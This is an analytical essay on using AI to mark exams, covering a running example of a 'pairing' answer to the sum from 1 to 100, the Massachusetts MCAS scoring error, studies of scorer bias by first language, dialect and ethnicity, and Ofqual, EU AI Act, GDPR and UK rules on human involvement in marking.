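A person has to read an answer properly to judge its mark, and reading is much of the work that automation is meant to save. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a lecturer who has 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each, a total of 75,000 words to read and 10,000 to write. If the lecturer still reads every essay, having AI draft the feedback saves only the writing. That could still be worthwhile, because writing is slower than reading. But markers of public exams mostly award marks without writing feedback, so they would save much less.

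Suppose a marker needs three minutes to mark an answer properly, and the board wants reviewers to take 80% less time, which leaves 36 seconds per answer. That is enough time to find 5050 and see that n(n+1)/2 is missing, but probably not to reconstruct an unfamiliar method. The reviewer would then repeat the literal reading that produced the wrong mark and approve that mark. Williamson acknowledges that adding human review without cancelling the efficiency gains is difficult, and leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

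The assessment industry objects that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired, are inconsistent and drift from the standard, which is why exam boards use double marking and moderation. The association wants AI judged by whether it makes assessment more accurate and fairer when used within those processes. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent answers to people when it had low confidence in its marks, and kept an audit trail so that they could examine any decision.

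It is fair to compare the software with human markers, who may also miss the pairing method, and a board shouldn't reject software for errors that its own markers make just as often. But a 91% agreement rate means that up to nine answers in every 100 get a different mark from the benchmark, and it doesn't show how many of those were unexpected answers or how many reached a person. An audit trail lets people reconstruct a decision later, but they will only do so if they have a reason to check it.

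The association has a stronger argument for using examiners where they add the most value. A principal examiner who reads 200 well-chosen answers and rules on the unfamiliar ones may do more for candidates than a team that glances at 50,000 marks. The ruling on pairing would apply to every candidate who used it. That examiner would in practice set the standard, though not decide each mark, and only if the sample included the answers that needed a ruling.

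This also depends on the board still having people who can make such rulings. Williamson lists the loss of assessment expertise as a risk if people do less marking. Examiners learn to recognise valid but unusual work partly by reading hundreds of ordinary scripts, so a board that gave people only the hardest answers might eventually struggle to find anyone qualified to judge them.

### How Massachusetts missed 1,400 wrong scores

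In 2025 a teacher in Massachusetts found an error that the state's checks had missed. The state had been considering software to score essays in its school tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), since at least 2018. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) lists faster results for pupils, parents and schools as a potential benefit.

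*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE), describes two of the designs in the table. The software is trained on thousands of essays that people have scored. In grade 10, when pupils are about 15 or 16, a person and the software each score every essay. In grades 3 to 8, the software gives the first score and people check 10% of the essays. Any essay that the software can't score goes to a person.

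In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some preliminary scores didn't fit her pupils' essays. She told her principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three essays. As Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), she thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

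After the department heard about the problem, its contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also had the score distributions of random batches checked again, and said the issue was resolved in early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores, or roughly one in 540, across 145 districts. The department described this as an average of one or two pupils per district, but these figures give an average of nearly ten essays per district.

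The department blamed a "temporary technical issue" and didn't tell Boston.com what had gone wrong. ClassCloud, an AI company that publishes a newsletter for school leaders, reports that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the software had taken points off pupils who quoted the passage without quotation marks. If so, the problem was how the software applied the criteria, which doesn't sound like a temporary fault. A vendor's newsletter is weak evidence, though, and the case is more informative about the checks than about how the software handles unanticipated answers.

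The human check failed even though it was large enough to catch the errors. A random 10% sample would include about 140 of the 1,400 wrongly scored essays on average, and would almost certainly include at least one. Perhaps the sample didn't cover the affected essays, or the readers gave better scores and nobody investigated the pattern. If people checked 75,000 essays, 140 errors would have lowered the overall agreement between people and software by less than 0.2 percentage points. Readers who could see the machine's scores might also have anchored on them.

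Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would have contained more of the wrongly scored essays, but they would still have made up about the same tiny share. The Lowell teacher knew her pupils and could compare a score with the work she expected from them. An exam board that marks anonymous scripts can't do that, but before confirming any zero it could have a person read the essay without seeing the score. That would have sent the third Lowell essay to a reader, but not the two whose scores were only one or two points out.

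## Are some candidates harmed more than others?

Some candidates are probably harmed more, but the evidence is much better for some groups than for others. Researchers have compared machine and human marks by writers' first language, ethnicity and gender, and have tested answers in dialect. For candidates who learned a method the rubric doesn't list, the evidence is mainly reasoning and a few examples. The group studies cover all of a group's answers, whether or not the rubric anticipated them, so they can't show how much of any difference comes from gaps in the rubric.

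| Candidates | Why a rubric might not cover their answers | Evidence that automated scorers treat them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | Unexpected wording or ways of organising an argument | Several essay studies, with mixed results |
| Speakers of other dialects | Grammar that a marker may take for a mistake | Experiments with essays and mathematics answers, on one dialect |
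| Disabled candidates | Unusual spelling or layout | Some older studies, and a small, uncertain difference in one from 2024 |
| Candidates who learned another method | Correct working that the rubric doesn't list | A plausible argument and individual cases |
| Unusually able candidates | Arguments that the examiner hadn't thought of | Good evidence that some scorers give too few top marks, but little about unforeseen arguments |

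### What would make scoring fair

Scoring is fair if marks have comparable validity across groups. Three marks out of three should be equally good evidence of the same knowledge, whoever earned them. Groups can still have different average marks, because they may differ in what they know, often after unequal schooling.

In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) define a fair test as one on which scores differ only because of the skills the test is meant to measure. People whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage on an English test, which the researchers consider acceptable because familiarity with the alphabet is relevant to understanding English.

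By the same reasoning, a scorer may take off marks for grammar in an English exam, but shouldn't in a question about the sum from 1 to 100. If a candidate writes "50 pairs, each make 101", the missing "s" has no bearing on whether she can sum a series. Taking off a mark for it would make her result less valid than the result of someone who gave the same argument in standard English.

In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) suggest two checks. The scorer should be about equally accurate for each group, and its average error, with marks that are too high offsetting marks that are too low, should be close to zero in each. An exam board needs both checks because a scorer can be equally accurate for two groups while its mistakes help one and hurt the other.

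### The standardised mean difference

Researchers usually express the average error as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which allows them to compare tests with different mark scales:

SMD = (mean machine mark − mean human mark) ÷ standard deviation of the human marks

The standard deviation measures how spread out the marks are. Some researchers instead divide by a standard deviation that pools the human and machine marks, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*.

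Suppose 1,000 candidates take a 100-mark paper that includes the question about the sum, and the human marks have a standard deviation of 10. The 100 candidates in group B all learned pairing at school, and the automated scorer gives each of them two marks fewer than the human markers do. Its other marks match the human ones.

| | Candidates | Mean human mark | Mean machine mark | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
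| **Group A** | 900 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| **Group B** | 100 | 60 | 58 | −0.20 |
| **Everyone** | 1,000 | 60 | 59.8 | −0.02 |

In 2012 David Williamson (not the Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper), Xi and Breyer proposed limits that testing organisations have since used widely. The SMD should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. The QWK or correlation between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below the figure for two human markers. Ofqual's Williamson notes that the three thought stricter limits might be advisable if software is the only marker.

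The scorer's SMD is well within the limit of 0.15 for all candidates together, but exceeds it for group B. If only 20 of the 100 candidates in group B had used pairing, the group's SMD would be −0.04, which is within the limit, although each of those 20 would still lose two marks. On the three-mark question alone, where the standard deviation might be about 1, the same losses would give an SMD of −0.40. A board that wants to find unanticipated answers should therefore compare groups question by question.

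### First language

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a scorer on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for speakers of other languages. There were 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The scorer was Gemma 3, an open Google model, which Gayed fine-tuned on 480 marked essays about other topics. Gayed then compared its scores with low, medium and high bands based on human raters' scores.

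The model gave the same band as the human raters to 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers', so a board that checked only overall accuracy would see little difference. But of the essays that human raters had put in the top band, the model also put 86% of German speakers' there and only 52% of Japanese speakers'. It also moved about half of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages up to the medium band, compared with a third of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

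Among candidates whom human markers placed in the same band, German speakers' automated scores averaged 0.55 standard deviations above the mean, while those of Japanese and Korean speakers averaged 0.34 below it. The spread within a band is small, so the gap between the European and East Asian groups was only 0.2 to 0.3 of a point on a scale that runs up to 5.

Some of this gap may be deserved. The top band covers scores from 4 to 5, and it contained 61% of the German speakers' essays but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' top-band essays may have been closer to 5. Gayed couldn't check this because the public data give only the bands. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the gap, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them, but the model scored Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers high. Gayed also cites Liu, Qi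 and Lu, who in 2025 tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection. That model marked German speakers 0.29 standard deviations too high, almost twice the 2012 limit.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American school students. The model marked each essay and, in a separate session, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English. When it guessed correctly, its marks were less accurate for non-native writers than for native writers, by about 0.2 of a point on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, that difference disappeared. The researchers found very little difference by gender.

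This doesn't prove that GPT-4o identified non-native writers and then marked them differently. A writer's first language is probably easiest to detect in essays with a lot of non-standard English, and those essays may be harder to mark anyway. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by first language.

### Ethnicity and disability

In 2024 Johnson and Zhang, two researchers at ETS, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by American students without telling it anything about the writers. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, reported that human markers gave the essays an average of 3.7 out of 6, while GPT-4o gave them 2.8. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human markers did, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

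Johnson and Zhang also had the model predict each writer's race or ethnicity, and concluded that it did this better than it predicted essay scores. According to Williamson, they thought the features that revealed ethnicity were also connected with the unfair differences in marks, but they couldn't say what those features were.

OpRaise found that newer models pull marks towards the middle, which may explain part of the extra loss. Human markers awarded 732 sixes where GPT-4o awarded three, and a scorer that almost never gives the top mark lowers marks most for the groups that earn it most often. Asian Americans had the highest human marks in this collection.

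The direction of such differences also varies between systems. An older ETS scoring system gave students from South Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human markers did, perhaps because some students had memorised polished paragraphs that only the human markers recognised as off topic. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so Johnson and Zhang's figures are mainly of historical interest.

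Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained an older model, XLNet, on human-marked essays from the same collection. Its overall SMD was only −0.01, but among students with the same human mark, it scored Black students 0.07 standard deviations lower than white students and girls 0.06 higher than boys. It also scored disabled students 0.07 lower than other students and English learners 0.10 lower than fluent speakers, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. The data don't record which disabilities students had, so the average could hide a larger effect on, for example, dyslexic writers. Madnani and colleagues cite older studies in which scorers' performance differed for candidates with disabilities.

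Comparing students with the same human mark sounds fair, but it can produce a gap where there is no bias, because human marks contain random error. In classical test theory, the best estimate of a candidate's true score is:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (mark − group mean)

Suppose the reliability is 0.75 and a candidate gets a mark of 4. If her group averages 4, the estimate of her true score is 4. If her group averages 3, the estimate is 3.75, because a mark above the group's average is more likely to include some luck. Among candidates with a mark of 4, a scorer that gave everyone their true score would therefore give those from the lower-scoring group a quarter of a mark less on average. This effect could explain some of the gaps that Kwako and Ormerod found, and some of the gaps between language groups in Gayed's study.

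### Dialect, unusual methods and unusual ability

Researchers can avoid that problem by changing only the wording of an answer. Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, collected 394 answers with features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar. One student wrote, "No. Because you is adding 200 and then subtracting 100." The researchers copied each answer and changed the chosen feature to standard English, so that "you is adding" became "you are adding". They then had GPT-4o mark both versions.

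These small changes did not affect the marks, although changes to the prompt did. The first result is encouraging for mathematics, where grammar shouldn't matter. But most of the copies still contained other non-standard grammar, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would have marked the same answers entirely in standard English.

Candidates who learned another method could be harmed more than others. SQA warned its examiners that a few schools might teach unusual methods. If one of those schools taught pairing and a scorer read the rubric literally, every pupil in the class would lose two marks. Mahinpei and colleagues' system did give some proofs lower grades because they differed from the instructor's, but the researchers didn't report whether the students who wrote them had anything in common, such as where they had studied before.

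Unusually able candidates are more likely to see something the examiner missed, as Denenberg did with the two pyramids. They also lose the most when a scorer avoids top marks. The missing sixes are good evidence of that second problem, but they don't show whether the essays that lost marks were original or just very good.

### When the human marks are biased

Judging a scorer by its SMD assumes that the human marks are correct. Suppose markers wrongly deduct five marks from every essay written in a certain dialect, on a paper where marks have a standard deviation of 10. A scorer that reproduces their marks exactly has an SMD of 0 for that group. A scorer that ignores the dialect and doesn't deduct the five marks has an SMD of +0.50, so it fails the 2012 limit because it is fairer than the markers. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that a gap between machine and human marks could mean that the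 model has added bias or removed it.

Any scorer trained on human marks can learn the markers' biases. Madnani and colleagues add that a model can also treat a group badly if the training data include too few of its members. Williamson points out that a general LLM given only a rubric doesn't learn from marked answers, so it avoids the first problem, but it may have picked up other biases from its training text.

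There is some evidence that a machine can be less biased than people. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments with essays in which human markers penalised the grammar of African American Vernacular English more heavily than poor writing, and GPT-4 was slightly less biased. Describing the dialect in the prompt, and asking the model to mark as if students had been told to write in their own voice, reduced the bias further but didn't remove it.

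Software might also help correct a marker's bias. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark a pupil's work with a randomly chosen name on it. Some would have no AI help, some an ordinary chatbot, and some an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. The trial would test whether AI narrows or widens any gap in marks between the names, but the registry entry has no results.

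A board can also test for bias without relying on human marks. It could write pairs of answers that make the same argument in different dialects, or with and without spelling mistakes, and check that the scorer gives both versions the same mark whenever the exam isn't meant to assess that difference.

### Who gets a human reading?

Referring doubtful answers to people can reduce these differences or make them worse. Suppose 100 candidates in each of two groups use pairing. The scorer gives every answer one mark, and people raise every answer they review to three. If the system refers 40 of group A's answers but only ten of group B's, perhaps because group B's wording is closer to the scorer's training answers, group A will average 1.8 marks and group B 1.2. Because the scorer applies the rubric literally and people apply it according to its purpose, the two groups are in effect marked against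 different criteria.

Human marking isn't always an advantage. Texas sends answers with a lot of slang to human markers, which helps pupils if the markers look past the wording to the meaning. But it could lower pupils' marks if the markers penalise dialect more heavily than the software does, as people did in the essay experiments. Reviewers who see the machine's mark may also only partly correct a harsh one.

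If the system refers a group's answers less often, more of that group's wrong marks go undetected. Deferral based on item response theory is likely to have this effect because it mainly refers answers on which strong candidates lost marks, so groups with lower average marks would get fewer second readings.

Equal accuracy across groups in the marks that the software keeps would be a better aim than equal referral rates, because a group whose answers the software often mismarks needs more referrals. To measure this accuracy, people could mark a random sample of each group's unreferred answers without seeing the software's marks.

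People need to check a larger share of the marks in small groups to find errors. Suppose the software keeps 720 of group A's marks and 80 of group B's, 5% of each are wrong, and people check one in ten. They have about a 98% chance of checking at least one of group A's wrong marks, but only a 34% chance for group B. Checking half of group B's answers would raise that chance to about 94% and add only 32 answers to check. To do this, the board has to know who belongs to each group, and it may have no record of candidates' first languages or the methods their schools teach.

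### Random and systematic error

Williamson reports that Newton, who studies assessment, argued in 2023 that parents, students and the wider public tend to tolerate random error more than systematic error. The public may therefore object more to an automated scorer's mistakes than to human markers' mistakes if the scorer's fall on the same people, even when both wrongly take the same total number of marks from candidates.

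Newton's explanation is that qualifications are part of a social contract. They share out opportunities according to what people have learned, not through bribery or family connections. An error breaks that contract if it seems to come from prejudice or partiality, but not if it comes from bad luck. Newton adds, only slightly ironically, that random error is "almost fair by definition".

Systematic errors also add up, while random ones partly cancel out. Siedahmed and colleagues consider an assignment with 25 problems worth four points each. If a scorer marks every one of a pupil's answers 0.2 points too low, the pupil loses five points out of 100. If the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the total error will typically be about one point (0.2 × √25), and it may be in the pupil's favour.

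Suppose 1,000 candidates in a national exam use pairing. If 50 people share the marking equally and 15 of them read the rubric literally, about 300 candidates lose two marks each. If one automated scorer marks every script and applies the rubric literally, all 1,000 lose those marks. The 300 have a real grievance, but which candidates lose marks depends on who happens to read their scripts, whereas with the scorer it depends on what their teachers taught them. If the same scorer marks their other papers, it may penalise them there for similar reasons, while a different human marker might not.

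Some people will probably find it harder to regard a scorer as perfectly impartial if they learn that its mistakes fall mainly on one group, even if it treats every script alike. But once somebody finds a systematic error, one ruling can correct it for all 1,000 candidates, whereas with human marking the board would have to work out which 300 had lost marks.

Correcting a group's average is harder to justify. Gayed suggests that calibration could remove the gap between language groups if further evidence shows that the gap is due to bias. But adding the same amount to every Japanese speaker's mark would also raise marks that were already right. It would make a candidate's result depend directly on her first language, which many people would see as partiality too.

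## What do exam regulators and the law require?

Most exam regulators and laws require a person to play some part in marking, but they rarely specify how closely that person must read the answers. England's exam regulator doesn't let AI be the only marker. EU law will require companies to design marking software so that people can oversee it, and data protection law gives candidates rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. An exam board could obey all these rules and still give the pairing candidate one mark out of three.

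### England's rule that a marker is a person

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations, including the boards that run GCSEs and A-levels. Its rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway Qualifications, one of those organisations, explains in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) that software can't meet this definition on its own. The rule also applies when a college marks its own students' work for a Gateway qualification.

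Ofqual wrote to every awarding organisation about this rule in September 2023. In a policy paper the following April, Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons for it. Marking decisions require human judgement, and AI's marks could be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency. Better software could remove the worry about unfairness, but its judgement still wouldn't be human, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before a board could rely on even a perfect scorer.

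The 2024 paper did not treat all marking software as AI. For example, it classed a computer that applies a marking grid set by human experts, and can't go beyond it, as an ordinary technical system. Oddly, for the sum from 1 to 100, software with three fixed rules that gives the pairing answer one mark wouldn't count as AI, but an LLM that gives the answer all three marks would, so a board couldn't use the LLM as the sole marker.

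The distinction makes sense because experts chose the fixed rules and can answer for them, whereas an LLM may extend a rubric without anyone at the board knowing. But while it protects the examiners' control over the rubric, it doesn't help a candidate whose good answer they overlooked.

In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It was more positive about using AI to check human marking and to train markers. Sir Ian Bauckham, the chief regulator, told MPs much the same that week, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). He suggested that AI could look for unexpected patterns in examiners' marks. If an exam board breaks Ofqual's rules, Ofqual can fine it or, as a last resort, withdraw the recognition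 that lets state-funded schools and colleges use the board's qualifications.

### What changed in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced the 2024 paper with a new version. The five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation, but the new version puts more weight on the economic benefits of AI. Its summary, which already covered AI's opportunities and its risks to coursework, now adds that responsible use could improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth. Ofqual also commits to keeping its rules proportionate, and it now addresses the paper to the business secretary as well as the ministers for education and science.

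The ban on AI as a sole marker appears to be unchanged. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf pupils, reproduces Ofqual's announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same" in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Companies that sell marking software seem to read it the same way. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* welcomes the update but notes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

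### How much human marking is enough?

A ban on sole marking doesn't settle how much of the work a person has to do. Williamson calls this "a key regulatory question" and leaves it unanswered. Ofqual's wording also varies. It usually rules out AI as the "sole" marker, but at one point Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. The extra word would affect any board that had software mark first and a person approve the result:

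| How the board marks the pairing answer | Is AI the sole marker? | Is AI the primary marker? |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks it and nobody reads it | Yes | Yes |
| AI gives it one mark and a person approves that mark | Arguable | Yes |
| A person and AI mark it separately, and a senior examiner settles any difference | No | Probably not |
| A person marks it and AI checks the mark | No | No |

If people check one machine mark in ten, the other nine count as marked by machine alone, unless Ofqual accepts a sample check as human involvement in every mark.

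The second row is the hardest to classify. A person has approved the mark, but reviewers often only partly correct a mark that is too harsh, and a hurried reviewer may never work out why the candidate multiplied 50 by 101. Ofqual's definition of an assessor suggests a possible test, since it describes marking as using criteria to judge what a learner has achieved. Someone who approves the machine's mark without reading the answer has not judged the learner's work. On that reading, a board would have to show that its reviewers read the answers, and it would then lose much of the saving from automated marking.

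### Can software exercise academic judgement?

Ofqual bases its rule on the view that marking is an act of academic judgement, in which a trained expert uses knowledge of the subject and experience of marking to decide what an answer deserves. It holds that current AI lacks "true semantic understanding and the capacity for human-like judgement". It also calls these systems black boxes, because even experts struggle to explain how they arrive at a mark. Bauckham told MPs that a candidate should be able to ask why an examiner gave one mark and not another.

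Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that this sort of demand can set a double standard, because nobody can inspect the processes in a judge's brain either. People explain their decisions by citing what they believed and wanted, and psychologists have found that such accounts are often wrong. Zerilli and colleagues think we should expect the same kind of explanation from software, and no more. An examiner who gives the pairing answer three marks can explain that pairing proves the total. An LLM can write the same sentence, and neither explanation reveals the process that produced the mark.

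Maclure (2021), in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason*, replies that this compares software with a person working alone, whereas societies give important decisions to institutions in which decision-makers have to give reasons, others can challenge those reasons, and mistakes can be corrected. A judge's private thinking may be as opaque as a neural network, but a higher court can overturn the ruling. Exam boards have a similar structure, with standardisation, team leaders, a principal examiner and reviews after results day.

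Zerilli and colleagues are right about individual explanations. Experienced markers do some of their work too quickly to describe it fully, so Ofqual can't justify its rule just by saying that nobody can see inside an LLM. But a team leader can hold markers to the reasons they give. If a marker says that pairing proves the total, the team leader can expect them to credit the next pairing answer too, and can ask for a re-mark if they don't. An LLM's explanation for one script may have no effect on how it marks the next.

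Maclure's reply explains why that matters, but it doesn't show that the marker has to be human. A board could build the same kind of institution around software. It could freeze the model, slip pre-marked scripts into its work and test it before results day on a thousand variations of the pairing answer, more than any human marker would tolerate. But the board would still need a person with the authority to decide that the rubric is wrong and to answer for that decision. This is a strong argument for keeping a principal examiner, but a weaker one for keeping every human marker.

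Ofqual's claim about understanding is difficult to test and supports the rule less than it seems to. GPT-6 Astra's totals on a physics exam came very close to human markers' totals, whether or not it understood the physics. A marker who understands series may still give an answer only one mark because they see no formula in it.

Ofqual also has an argument that doesn't depend on what AI can do. It describes qualifications as a social contract, in which students work for years on the understanding that trained examiners will mark their exams. In an article for Tes, an education magazine, it calls this one of students' "legitimate expectations". If a board switched to software halfway through a two-year course, students could reasonably object even if the marks became more accurate. But Ofqual says students "currently" have this expectation, so the argument would weaken if the public came to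 trust machine marking.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and places its strictest duties on those it classes as "high-risk". An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education. An LLM that marks a national exam would clearly qualify.

The Act makes an exception for some systems that don't materially influence a decision. One example in its preamble is software that checks a teacher's grades afterwards and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. Software might therefore escape the high-risk rules if it only flagged a marker's treatment of the pairing answer, but it would not if it marked the answer itself.

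Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output in a particular case
- stop it safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as an exam board, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The board must also tell candidates that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

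None of this obliges a person to read every answer. For exam marking, the Act requires only oversight in proportion to the risk, the context and how independently the system works. Legislators wrote a stricter rule for police who use AI to identify someone from biometric data. In those cases, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm the match separately before anybody acts on it.

Suppose a scorer gives the pairing answer one mark. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to raise it to three, and must know enough about the system to suspect that it undervalues unlisted methods. But the board may have complied with the Act even if nobody opens the candidate's script, and she would then lose two marks. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. A candidate could use this right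 to find out how the board had marked her paper, but she would first have to suspect a mistake.

Exam boards don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI systems used in education as 2 December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same month. The first main summer exams under the rules will therefore be those of 2028. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so it would probably cover a British board that used AI to mark exams for schools in Spain.

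### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must have safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

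EU data protection law covers exam scripts. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and asked to see his script. The court held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. It also said that candidates can't use their right to correct personal data to improve their answers after the exam.

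A grade that decides a university place probably affects a candidate significantly enough for Article 22. It is harder to say when software alone has decided the grade, because an exam board can point to the official who signs off the results. The court considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA's software calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and lenders use the score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

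The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender that made the formal decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duties under Article 22.

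By the same reasoning, a machine's mark could be the decision if the people who sign it off almost always accept it. The comparison isn't exact, since SCHUFA's score predicts behaviour and a mark judges work a candidate has already done. The number of marks that software awards would probably matter too. If people marked questions worth 97 marks and software marked only the three-mark sum, a court might well find that people had decided the grade. If software marked the whole paper, the grade would come from adding up its marks and comparing the total with the grade boundaries, which is much closer to the credit case.

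In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities say that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who had the formal power to change marks but knew no mathematics wouldn't meet that standard, because they couldn't tell whether the pairing candidate's mark was right.

Where Article 22's safeguards apply, the pairing candidate could insist that a person look at her answer. A review wouldn't guarantee her three marks, because the person may apply the rubric as literally as the software did.

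### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add further detail through regulations.

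The new rules are also more permissive. An organisation can generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Data protection law would therefore let a British exam board rely on an automated scorer alone in many cases, but Ofqual's rule prevents this for regulated qualifications in England.

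The two tests could also lead to different conclusions about the same reviewer. Suppose a hurried reviewer sees 5050 but no formula in the pairing answer, and approves the one mark the machine gave. The board could argue that this involvement was meaningful, because the reviewer was qualified, looked at the script and could have changed the mark. The candidate could reply that it wasn't meaningful in her case, because the reviewer never considered the method that two of her marks depended on. Ofqual could accept the board's argument and still find that the software was the primary marker.

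### Academic judgement at university

Universities award their own degrees, so Ofqual's rule doesn't cover them. In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted a university's own complaints process can usually go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). But the Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The courts take a similar position, and one judge described any view they might take on such matters as "jejune and inappropriate".

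If a lecturer gives the pairing answer one mark because the course was about using the formula, the student can't ask the OIA to decide that it deserves three, but she can complain that the university broke its own procedures.

Jim Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) argues that AI could weaken this protection for universities. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The protection assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed a view. Dickinson points out that "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.

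The OIA has already considered a related complaint, in which an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation and the university denied it. In a summary from July 2025, the OIA accepted that the marker's own description of the marking could outweigh an AI detection tool's result. That defence relied on the marker being able to describe doing the marking, and a lecturer who had only approved a machine's mark would have a much weaker account to give.

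Dickinson's argument is convincing for marks that nobody has thought about, but it doesn't show that every use of AI removes the protection. Software might give the pairing answer one mark. If the lecturer then reads the working and decides that the course required the formula, an expert has formed a view. If the lecturer approves the mark without reading the answer, the student can argue that nobody exercised academic judgement. Even if she wins, the likely remedy is that an academic marks the answer properly, and that academic could also give it one mark.

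### Appeals against a machine's mark

A GCSE or A-level candidate who doubts a mark must normally ask their school to request a review from the exam board. The reviewer must be a person, because Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers reviewing as well as marking. Reviewers correct a mark only if they find a marking error, which broadly means a mark that nobody could reasonably have given. The school can then appeal to the board and, after that, ask Ofqual to check whether the board followed the rules.

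Whether a review would help the pairing candidate depends on the rubric. If it tells markers to credit any valid method, one mark is an error and the reviewer should raise it to three. If it mentions only the formula, the reviewer may decide that a reasonable marker could have given one mark, and leave the mark unchanged. A review checks the marking against the rubric, so it may not help a candidate when the rubric itself is at fault.

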